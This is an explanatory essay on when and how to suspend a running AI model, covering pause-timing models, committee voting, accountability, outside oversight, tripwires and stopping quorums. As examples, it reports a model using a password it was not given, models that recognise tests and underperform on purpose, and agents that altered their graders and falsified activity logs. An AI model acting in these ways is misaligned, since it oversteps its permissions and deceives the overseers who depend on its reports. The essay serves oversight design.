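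Such a test is crude, but it can change the estimated risk a lot. The seven possible risk levels average 50%. Leaving aside the safety work done between tests, one pass lowers that average to about 20% and a second pass lowers it to 12%, while one failure raises it to 80%. Repeated tests are good at exposing a system that is almost certain to end in disaster, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

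When tests are available, the best plan is to decide in advance how to respond to each result, so that a system that keeps passing launches early and one that keeps failing waits. Bostrom finds that this does better than any fixed delay, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results. A company that has already announced its restart date has given up most of that advantage.

None of these calculations includes a competitor. Bostrom separately discusses a leading developer that pauses, using its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. If the evidence of danger is strong enough, the rival may agree to stop as well.

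### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

Bostrom puts all the danger on the day of the launch, whereas the committee's AI model is already running and could do harm on any day. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works with hazard instead, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Gan, an economist, separates two sources of it. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and adds up month by month. *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable one, and depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. The formula for the monthly hazard is

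λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

If a company takes twice as long to cover the same range of capability and learns nothing about safety in the extra time, its step hazard stays the same and its state hazard doubles. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if researchers use the extra time to learn more about safety. Pausing development removes the step hazard, but the current model stays in use and its state hazard continues. The committee's suspension goes further by switching that model off.

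Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a fixed time late. The deadline represents the lead over a rival. Both promises depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. A short delay is enough to keep the hazard within the ceiling if research is productive, but meeting the same ceiling may take years if it is weak.

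The numerical scenario covers a period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. If all the company's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2, which fits within the 30 months available. But if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

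Gan then describes a rule that can. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety and does not advance capability. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, following that path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety research. The company keeps both promises if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two.

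Gan says that these figures come from judgments. The 18 months, the 75% and the year of delay are from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan inferred the productivity of research from the same group's guess that a stricter regime could reduce the 75% to 40%, and from an assumption about what that regime would amount to. In surveys, AI researchers give a median estimate of 5 to 10% for the chance of such a catastrophe. Lowering the starting risk and the ceiling by the same proportion leaves the 57% and 69% unchanged, so those two figures depend less on the AI Futures Project's pessimism than the 8% does.

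Perhaps the most useful result is that better evidence can reduce the services lost to delay. A regulator who could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed could use a version that starts with seven and a half months of safety work and loses fewer services, 4.1% of the five-year total. A regulator who instead fixes how much computing power goes to each activity would know the dates in advance, but not the level of danger. Under one such rule, which slows development by a year, catastrophe becomes 5.4 percentage points more likely if the research turns out to be useless.

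Gan also tests Bostrom's case for a late pause. Under the scenario's main assumptions, a year's pause works best at the beginning, where it reduces the 75% risk to 15%. Waiting until about the ninth month is clearly better only when safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn early on loses its value. Even then, waiting only lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%. A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

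### What other models leave out

Writers before Gan disagree less about the mathematics than about whose losses to count and what people can learn. Damon Binder's 2021 model has almost the same structure as Bostrom's formula. Let b be the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, wipes out humanity, and r the share of the AI risk that safety work removes each year. Launching is best once the risk has fallen to b / (b + r). If b is 0.1% and r is 10%, that threshold is about 1%. Bostrom's formula, with the same safety progress, accepts a risk of almost 19%. Most of the difference comes from what each counts as the loss from waiting. Binder counts the small chance that everyone dies, while Bostrom counts the 2.5% of people who die in an ordinary year. A government worried about its own survival might put b at 1% and launch when the risk is about 9%.

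The economist Charles Jones (2024) starts with an AI that is already available, which brings him closer to the committee's position. In Jones's simplest version, as Houlden explains in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), people choose in advance how long to leave the AI on. While it runs, the economy grows unusually fast and there is a constant yearly risk of extinction, and both stop when they shut it down.

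Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year. Leaving the AI on is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because additional goods matter less to them. If it starts at six and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, it reaches ten after 40 years, with a total risk of 33%. If the benefit of further consumption fades faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the multiple reaches ten after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. So the best shutdown date can move by decades depending on how fast that benefit fades, which has nothing to do with AI. Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model will also accept far more risk if the AI lowers death rates.

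Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study how quickly society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the harms, and they favour gradual adoption. Companies left to themselves move too fast because they don't bear all of the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in Gan's account, don't assume that anyone knows how the learning will go. They find that the rule that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which changes as evidence about the danger comes in.

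| Model | Learning | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Risk falls at known rates; one version adds tests | None |
| Gan | Safety knowledge grows at an unknown rate | A fixed limit on delay |
| Binder | Risk falls at a known rate | None |
| Jones | None; the yearly risk is known and constant | None |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Society learns about harms over time | Companies that ignore some of the damage, but no race |
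| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The rule must work however the learning happens | No race |
| Tan | Not the main concern | A race in which each side fears the other will move first |

The committee faces both a rival who reacts and evidence that arrives during the pause, but no model in the table includes both, so the members shouldn't use any of them to set the length of a pause in months. The models are more useful for showing which facts would make a pause longer or shorter.

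### What the committee could learn in three months

Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a business should commit to an irreversible investment only when it expects to lose more by delaying than it would gain from the information it gets by waiting. Before voting on a three-month suspension, the seven members can apply this rule by asking what they expect to learn in those three months and whether it could change their decision.

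Engineers could learn a good deal in the password case. They could give saved copies of the model hundreds of similar tasks with a password within reach, and see how often the copies use it. They could check whether the model also ignores other kinds of limits, and whether a fix that works for passwords works for those. They won't learn in three months whether the company's next model will be safe.

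Whether a suspension could change the decision depends on how reliable the tests are. In the earlier example, suppose the tests catch a dangerous model half the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. A bad result would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 36%, and a good one would lower it to 6%. The threshold for giving up the model at the end of the suspension is about 15%, so the two results lead to different decisions. Suspension is then worth $9.6 million, compared with $8 million for carrying on. If the tests catch a dangerous model only 20% of the time, a bad result would still lead the committee to shut the model down, but suspension is worth only $6.6 million, less than carrying on. If the only plan is to interview the staff who saw the incident, and nothing they say could move the probability outside 8 to 12%, the suspension would achieve nothing because no vote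 would change.

The members should ask the same question about shorter periods. The engineers may find out most of what they can in the first two weeks, and a company whose lead is only a few months can wait two weeks much more easily than three months.

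## One person, a committee or a rule fixed in advance

Anyone can apply the formula for the action threshold, but people put different numbers into it, so a company has to choose whose numbers to use. It can give the decision to one person, such as its head of security, or to a committee, such as the seven members. It can also fix a rule in advance that suspends the AI model when something measurable happens, so nobody has to decide on the day. The company could also give any of these powers to outsiders.

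The choice between a person, a committee and a fixed rule affects independence, accountability and legitimacy as well as accuracy and speed. Independence is the ability to decide against the people who profit from keeping the model running. Accountability means someone must explain the decision afterwards and face consequences if it was careless. A decision is legitimate if the people who bear the risk have good reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen differently.

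| | One person | Committee | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | As good as that person's judgement | Better, if members make different mistakes | As good as the measurement; no help with dangers nobody foresaw |
| Speed | Minutes, if the person is awake | Hours or days | Seconds |
| Independence | One person to pressure or dismiss | Several people to pressure, often with one employer | Nobody to pressure on the day, but somebody sets and measures the trigger |
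| Accountability | Clear | Easily blurred | Lies with the rule's authors, who may have left |
| Legitimacy | Weak | Depends on who sits on it | Strong if those at risk agreed to it beforehand |

### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for committees goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%.

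Suppose each of the seven members is right 80% of the time. A member deciding alone would be wrong in 20% of cases, while the majority is wrong only when three or fewer members are right. If q is each member's chance of being right, the probability of exactly k correct votes is

w × q^k × (1 − q)^(7 − k)

where w is the number of ways to pick k people out of seven. With q at 0.8, this gives 2.87% for three correct votes, 0.43% for two, 0.04% for one and almost nothing for none. The majority is therefore wrong in 3.3% of cases. One person would have to be right almost 97% of the time to do as well.

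The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether the model tends to ignore its limits. Whether to accept a 1% risk to save a month's work is partly a question of values, and counting votes can't show which values are right.

Members must also be right more often than a coin flip. If each of seven members is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time, which is worse than letting one member decide. An overall success rate can mislead when danger is rare. If one in ten such models is dangerous, a member who always votes to keep the model is right 90% of the time, yet a committee of seven such members would miss every dangerous one. Members need to be better than chance both at recognising dangerous models and at recognising safe ones.

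One person can decide better than a committee when the members' skill is unequal. If one member of a committee of seven is right 95% of the time and the other six only 60%, a majority vote is right 81% of the time, so the company would do better to let the expert decide. But it would have to know who the expert is, which is hard when nobody has decided many such cases.

### When all seven make the same mistake

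The condition most likely to fail is independence. Suppose that in 30% of cases the members don't really judge for themselves, and all seven repeat one shared signal that is right 80% of the time. In the other 70% they judge independently. The majority's error rate is then

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 3.3% = 8.3%

That rate is still much lower than one person's 20%, but it is two and a half times the rate for a fully independent committee. Adding more members soon stops reducing it.

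| Members | Error if fully independent | Error if they share one signal in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | 6% |

A committee of any size would have an error rate of at least 6% here, because its members share a wrong signal in 6% of cases. Cutting the shared cases from 30% to 10% would reduce a seven-member committee's error rate to 5%, a bigger improvement than adding four members.

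Shared error can also make a unanimous vote less reliable than a split one. In this example, 7–0 votes are wrong 13% of the time and 6–1 votes only 0.1% of the time, because a single dissent proves that the members weren't all repeating the same signal. On a real committee, dissent is evidence of this but not proof. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who controls decisions at AI companies, cites a rule in the Babylonian Talmud that the accused went free if every judge voted guilty. The reasoning was that such a court had stopped looking for anything in his favour.

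Nobody has measured how often members of an AI company's committee make the same error, but there are reasons to fear they often do. They rely on the same evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for an AI effort run by the US government, cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested and may underperform on purpose. If the model under review behaved well only during tests, all seven members would see the same reassuring result.

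All seven also work for the same company and know which vote its chief executive would prefer. If they hold shares in the company, they all lose money when a suspension lowers its value. Finally, they hear the same briefing. If the security team describes the password incident as a configuration error, every member starts from that description, and discussion may not reveal what the team left out.

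### What experiments found

The jury theorem describes people who vote without talking. Economists have tested real groups, partly because most central banks set interest rates by committee. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, ran two experiments with groups of five students, most of them from Princeton. Blinder was a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and his time there had left him thinking that committees were slow.

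In one experiment, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and students had to say which colour. They earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost one point for every draw they waited after the change. In each of 20 sessions, five students played some rounds alone and some as a group, so the researchers could compare each group with its own members.

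Groups chose the right colour 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. Groups waited for 6.6 draws on average and individuals for 6.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups' advantage in accuracy shrank to about three percentage points when the researchers left out the early rounds, when players were still learning.

That improvement is much smaller than the jury theorem predicts. If five people are each wrong 15.7% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority should be wrong only 3% of the time, but the groups were wrong 10.7% of the time. This is probably because all five students watched the same balls, so an unlucky run of draws misled everyone. One flawed evaluation could mislead all seven committee members in the same way.

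In the other experiment, students set an interest rate for 20 imaginary quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% while a hidden shock pushed the economy off course. Groups scored 88.3 out of 100 and individuals 85.3. Groups' first rate change was in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals, and groups again needed no more data than individuals before acting. The average, median and best scores of a group's members did not reliably predict how well the group did.

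In *Committees Versus Individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) of the Bank of England ran a modified version of the interest-rate experiment with 170 London School of Economics students in 34 committees of five. The committee's median vote set the rate, and members saw one another's votes without names. Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. Part of that gap came from practice, because some of the individual rounds came before the committee rounds. The fairer comparison is with the last four rounds, when experienced players were on their own again and averaged 51.

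Lombardelli and colleagues found that committees did better partly because the majority could outvote a poor player. But committees also beat their own median members, which suggests that players learned from one another's votes. Discussion brought no measurable improvement, with committees scoring 67 when they could talk and 69 when they couldn't. The researchers doubt the same would hold for real policy, which is far more complicated. They also say their results offer no guidance on a committee's size or membership, or on how to organise its discussion.

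Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, later tested the effect of group size with 252 Berkeley students. Groups again did better than individuals, scoring 86.6 against 81.1. After allowing for members' ability, groups of eight scored only 1.3 points more than groups of four, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results support using a committee, but they come from students playing a game many times with quick feedback and an agreed way to score. The seven members vote once, without an agreed score, and may never find out whether they were right. Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much data a group wanted before acting. They didn't time the discussions, but they were quite certain that groups took longer by the clock. An extra hour of discussion hardly matters for a central bank, but it could matter a great deal when a model is running unsupervised tasks.

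### When a group makes a bias worse

Voting works best against mistakes that differ from person to person, but a bias pushes most people the same way. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in judgement*, found no general answer to whether groups or individuals are more biased. Some past experiments had found more bias in groups, and others had found more in individuals. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that the answer depends most on how the group turns its members' opinions into a decision, but also on the size of the group, the kind of bias and how strongly individuals have it.

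The committee's error rate depends heavily on how its seven members reach a decision. Suppose the model has run for months without visible damage, and each member has a 60% chance of wrongly taking this as proof of safety. Under majority voting, the committee makes this mistake 71% of the time. If instead any member who sees the mistake can convince the others, the committee makes it only when all seven do, about 3% of the time. If each member's chance of making the mistake were 40%, majority voting would lower the committee's rate to 29%. Majority voting therefore reduces a bias that affects a minority of members and increases one that affects most of them.

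Hard problems make this worse. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* reports two experiments on how people combine uncertain evidence. When probabilities were extreme and some evidence was much stronger than the rest, individuals could become less accurate as they received more information. Majority voting worked well on some problems but didn't reduce the bias on the hardest ones. The seven members face both conditions because a catastrophe is unlikely and their tests vary in quality, so giving them more information won't necessarily improve their judgment.

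### Who answers for the decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues object to committees for a different reason. They want every important decision about an AI system to have an identifiable owner: "Not a committee, function, or title, but a person". If seven people vote to keep a model running and it causes a disaster, each can say that the others agreed, or that the security team should have warned them more clearly. A single named decision-maker can't spread responsibility across a group.

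They propose a written record, completed before anyone acts, that shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether somebody could still stop or undo it. People would add the results afterwards. The public would see the name of anyone who overrode a warning, but an independent supervisor would keep critics' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

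One reply is that the seven can still vote while one person, such as the chair, is accountable for their record. In half the sessions of the 2008 Berkeley experiment, the best individual player became the group's leader, broke ties, announced decisions and earned double points. Groups with a leader did no better than groups without one, but they did not do significantly worse. This is weak evidence for the committee's case, because a student leader had little power and nothing to fear from a bad decision.

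If the chair must sign whatever four of the seven decide, he or she could be blamed for a decision that he or she voted against and couldn't prevent. Sweden's 1809 constitution, an example cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, avoided this problem. A decision by the king was void unless a minister also signed it, and the minister who signed then answered for it. But a chair with the same right to refuse would have a veto, which would again give one person control over much of the outcome.

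It is fairer for each member to answer for their own vote, with written reasons, and for the chair to answer for what the chair controls. The chair is then responsible for whether the committee meets, whether all seven members see the evidence, whether someone replies to the objections, and whether engineers carry out the decision. If the committee doesn't meet to vote, the model keeps running, and without a responsible chair nobody answers for that.

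This division would meet most of the objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues say they want to prevent decisions from getting lost in a group, and don't want one person to carry the blame for a whole institution's failure. They even allow at one point that a named body could be responsible for a decision. But the division can't make one person answerable for a 4–3 vote.

Making someone personally answerable can also distort the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A chair who expects the public to judge any disaster may stop the model too readily. A chair whose bonus depends on the company's progress may stop it too rarely, because colleagues see what the company loses in every suspension but never see the harm it prevented. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging people by how well they decided on the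 evidence they had, whatever the outcome, though they concede that this only narrows the problem. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them a stake in this approach. The group offers no evidence that decisions are more accurate when a named person is answerable for them.

### People outside the company

If the chair and all six colleagues work for the company, they aren't independent, even if they keep good records. Drawing on three years at OpenAI, Saunders argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that decisions that risk disaster should rest on the broadest legitimate authority available, and that at least some of the people deciding should have no conflict of interest. Saunders applies this to safety staff as well as executives, because people who have spent years building a system and making it safe find it hard to think critically about how it could fail.

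According to Saunders, OpenAI's original safety framework had a safety group advise on whether a system was safe enough to release, but the chief executive made the decision and could overrule the group. At the time, OpenAI also had exit agreements that threatened departing employees with the loss of valuable shares if they criticised the company. A member of the safety group who dissented could therefore have lost their job and the freedom to explain why. OpenAI took steps to undo those agreements after public pressure.

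In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI companies should have neither a vote nor a veto over efforts to halt their work. A chief executive who wanted to stop might lose the job to someone who didn't, and other companies would continue anyway. They advise governments to consult independent researchers and people who understand AI chips, data centres and how to monitor foreign compliance.

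Yudkowsky and Soares write about a worldwide halt to the race for superintelligence, which they believe would otherwise kill everyone. Their advice fits a single model less well, because the people who know most about the password incident work for the company. But the company's engineers could give evidence without having a vote.

Bringing in outsiders can also make a committee more accurate, even if they know somewhat less. If seven people judge fully independently and are each right 75% of the time, their majority is wrong in 7.1% of cases. The figure is 8.3% for seven insiders who are each right 80% of the time but all rely on the same signal in 30% of cases. The outsiders' advantage disappears if they read only the company's own summary.

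Hastings-Woodhouse describes one form a public body could take. An Act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts binding power over training and using the most capable models. One precedent is the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, though it can only make recommendations. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party.

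The first difficulty is that nobody has settled what counts as expertise in AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A long list of machine-learning publications is therefore a poor qualification, but people chosen only because they study catastrophe could share a different bias. Outside supervisors also depend on the company for access and explanations, and many have worked for an AI company or hope to.

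Companies and governments can also object that outsiders might leak secrets. Saunders accepts that this is sometimes a good reason, but wants it to be based on a specific threat, and suggests consulting people in advance about hypothetical cases that reveal no secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify the contents of a decision record, but never its existence.

Concentrated power is harder to deal with. A body that can stop any model can also decide who can use the most powerful technology. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but admits that the two overlap, since fear of a rival can change how much risk a board accepts. A board that can only stop a model is less dangerous than one that can direct how anyone uses it.

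Outside authority is also useless if nobody uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator had wide powers and raised concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. AI companies have given outsiders less power than that. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that the evaluators could only look and report. The researchers found no leading AI company that had named an outsider who could stop anything.

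### Tripwires

A rule fixed in advance lets people make the decision before anyone knows whom it will inconvenience. In 1988 the New York Stock Exchange adopted a rule that halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, so that nobody has to make that decision during a panic. An AI company could similarly adopt a rule that if a model uses a password it wasn't given, it loses network access at once and engineers suspend it within the hour.

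A shutdown rule fixed in advance is fast and hard to argue with. No vote takes place, so an executive who wants to keep the model running can't win over a wavering committee member. The executive would have to cancel the rule openly, which is much harder to defend than adjourning a meeting.

But people still have to use judgement when they write the rule and when they apply it. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". In the password case, someone could argue that the company did give the model the password, since it was in a log file the model had permission to read. Whoever settles that question decides whether the model keeps running.

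Measurement can fail too. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the UN, report that AI agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs during evaluations at OpenAI in July 2026. A tripwire that depended on those logs would never have triggered. The logs have to come from a separate system that the model can't access, preferably one operated by people who don't gain from keeping the model running.

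In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse found that AI companies' safety frameworks generally named the dangerous capabilities that would trigger a response, but not always the tests or scores that would show a model had them. Only xAI had named the benchmarks it would use, and it hadn't said which scores would count. A company that doesn't set scores in advance puts off deciding what should trigger a response until the pressure is greatest. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends setting the level at which staff must report a capability well below the level at which work must stop, so that a stop doesn't come as a surprise.

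A precise rule can still be too sensitive. Suppose staff give the model 2,000 tasks a day and the tripwire triggers wrongly on one task in 10,000. The company would stop the model needlessly about every five days, and engineers would soon look for ways around the rule. It makes sense to let a sensitive tripwire cut off one tool or pause one task, and to require stronger evidence before it suspends the whole model.

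### From minutes to months

How much time the committee has depends on how quickly the harm could grow, and on how long the proposed stop would last.

| Time before a decision is needed | Who should decide | What they can order |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A tripwire, or any engineer on duty | A brief halt |
| Hours | One named executive on call | A halt until the committee meets |
| Days or weeks | The committee, preferably with outside members | A suspension, with an investigation |
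| Months or longer | The committee together with an outside or public body | A long suspension or permanent shutdown |

A vote isn't practical when there are only minutes to act. Tripwires can deal with foreseeable dangers, but people on duty have to handle the rest. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any technical employee should be able to halt a training run by telling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A written justification would follow within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board within several more hours. A dishonest employee could use this power to sabotage the company's work, but the damage is limited if a halt lapses after an hour without senior approval. Toyota workers can similarly stop a production line, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish them for it.

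If a model acts too fast for any person to intervene, the important decision is whether to start it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would either require two people's approval to run such a model or prohibit it.

When a decision is needed within a few hours, one person has the advantage, because an executive can find out what happened in the time it would take to wake and brief seven people. One person's 20% error rate is also easier to accept if the halt lasts only until the next morning, when others can correct a mistake. When there are days or weeks to decide, the committee's greater accuracy is worth the wait, and the company can bring in outsiders who don't depend on the original briefing.

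Whether to stop the AI for many months depends largely on whose losses count, and seven employees have no special claim to decide that for patients or future generations. The legitimacy of this decision therefore matters more than its speed.

None of this helps if nobody recognises the problem. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. Giving engineers a clear way to report something odd to the person who can stop the model may save more time than a faster vote.

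In the password case, the tripwire would cut the model's network access within seconds. An executive on call would read the security team's first report and extend the halt overnight, under his or her own name. Two days later, the committee's seven members could meet to vote on a three-month suspension, using copies of the logs that the model had never been able to change.

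## How many votes to stop, and how many to restart

A seven-member committee that considers a missed stop 99 times as bad as a needless one can often do better by requiring a number of votes other than four to stop the AI. Most members will expect four votes to decide the matter. Majority rule treats the two mistakes alike, which makes sense when they are about equally bad.

### What each quorum costs

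Suppose the members judge independently and are equally skilled. Each votes to stop a dangerous model 80% of the time, and wrongly votes to stop a safe one 20% of the time. Before the vote, the probability that the model is dangerous is 5%. With a needless stop costing 1 and a missed stop costing L, the expected loss is

0.05 × L × (share of dangerous models missed) + 0.95 × 1 × (share of safe models stopped)

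| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped | Expected loss, L = 99 | Expected loss, L = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 79% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 42% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 15% | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.20 | 17 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.5% | 0.74 | 74 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.04% | 2.1 | 212 |
| 7 | 79% | 0.001% | 3.9 | 395 |

When L is 99, the best quorum is three, one short of a majority. When L is 9,999, it is two. In both cases, a committee that needs six or seven votes to stop does worse than a company that suspends the model without a vote, which would have an expected loss of 0.95.

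Three members can overrule four because the committee should stop the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above the action threshold of 1%, even if it is probably safe. The starting probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Each vote to stop multiplies the odds of danger by four, because a member is four times as likely to cast it when the model is dangerous (80%) as when it is safe (20%). Each vote to keep divides the odds by four. After three votes to stop and four to keep, the odds are 1 to 76, or a probability of 1.3%. The majority is very probably right that the model is safe, but the probability of danger is still above the threshold. With only two votes to stop and five to keep, it falls below 0.1%, and the committee should keep the model.

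The same reasoning gives the best quorum for other losses, still with a 5% probability of danger before the vote:

| How many times worse a missed stop is than a needless one | Best stopping quorum |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 5 | Five |
| 5 to 76 | Four |
| 76 to about 1,200 | Three |
| 1,200 to about 19,500 | Two |
| 19,500 to about 311,000 | One |

Letting one voter veto continued use is therefore right only when a missed stop is many thousands of times worse than a needless one. Otherwise, one vote to stop against six to continue is too weak a sign of danger. The best quorum also depends on the starting probability. For L = 99, the best quorum is four if that probability is 1% instead of 5%, and two if it is 50%.

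Shared mistakes further weaken the case for a single veto. In the earlier example of shared error, all seven members repeat the same wrong signal in 6% of cases. A dangerous model then gets no votes against it, so even a quorum of one wouldn't stop it. For L = 99, three votes remain best, but the expected loss rises from 0.16 to 0.47. For L = 9,999, these shared errors alone add about 30 to the expected loss under any quorum, while suspending the model without a vote has an expected loss of 0.95. When the stakes are that high and everyone relies on the same evaluation, the company should suspend the model without a vote until it has better evidence.

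### Quorums for cautious and reluctant members

In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off by comparing how organisations screen projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, any one unit can approve it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but reject more good ones, and committees fall in between. If the project is running the model for another month, a stopping quorum of one works like a hierarchy because all seven members have to agree to continue.

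Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best voting rule for such groups. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* summarises their finding that the threshold should depend on the group's size and on how reliable the members' evidence is. When members differ in skill, the best rule also weights each member's vote in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that the member is right.

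In the earlier committee of one expert (right 95% of the time) and six weaker members (60%), the expert's vote has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and each of the others has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the two mistakes cost the same and danger is as likely as safety, the expert should decide alone, since the other six weights add up to 2.43. With a 5% probability of danger and L = 99, the expert's vote is still enough to stop the model, but if the expert votes to keep it, five of the other six can overrule the expert by voting to stop.

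A company seldom knows its members' accuracy well enough to set such weights. It may more easily observe how readily they vote to stop, which greatly affects the best quorum. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that a large group can reduce both kinds of error only if its quorum, as a share of the members, lies between the members' false-alarm rate and their correct-detection rate. Majority rule does not meet this condition when both rates are above half or both are below half. In some of those cases, a large group using majority rule is less accurate than a single member.

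Here are three committees of seven whose members have roughly the same skill but different habits. The prior is 5% and L is 99, as before.

| How members vote | Votes to stop a dangerous model | Votes to stop a safe model | Best quorum | Expected loss at the best quorum | Expected loss if three can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 97% | 55% | Six | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | Three | 0.16 | 0.16 |
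| Reluctant | 50% | 5% | One | 0.33 | 1.13 |

When cautious members vote, they already allow for how harmful it would be to miss a dangerous model. If the company then lowers the quorum for the same reason, it counts that harm twice and stops 85% of safe models. Reluctant members want strong evidence before they vote to stop, so even one such vote deserves attention. The company should therefore tell members which question to answer, because nobody can interpret the count if some answer one question and some another. It should set a low quorum if it asks "Is this model probably dangerous?" and a higher one if it asks "Is the danger high enough to justify a suspension?"

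Evidence from medicine suggests that pooling can work as the theory predicts. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* reports that, under each of three rules for combining radiologists' judgements, larger groups caught more true cases, raised fewer false alarms, and did better than the best radiologist in the group. The gains levelled off at about nine people. But radiologists work on a familiar kind of problem for which the correct answer is often known later, and the committee has neither advantage.

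### The unilateralist's curse

A quorum of one has a further problem that doesn't depend on anyone being careless or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take some action alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the action's value. If anyone who thinks the action is worthwhile goes ahead, the decision belongs to whoever has the most favourable estimate, and that person has probably overestimated. If p is each person's chance of wrongly favouring a harmful action, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

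1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's main example, the action's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly favour the action 16% of the time. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them wrongly takes the action is about 50%, and with seven people it is 70%.

The curse applies to releasing AI models. Suppose seven companies have similar models and six decide that publishing the weights is too dangerous. If the seventh judges the risk acceptable, it can publish its weights despite the other six companies' decisions. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who expected little harm to start a rabbit plague.

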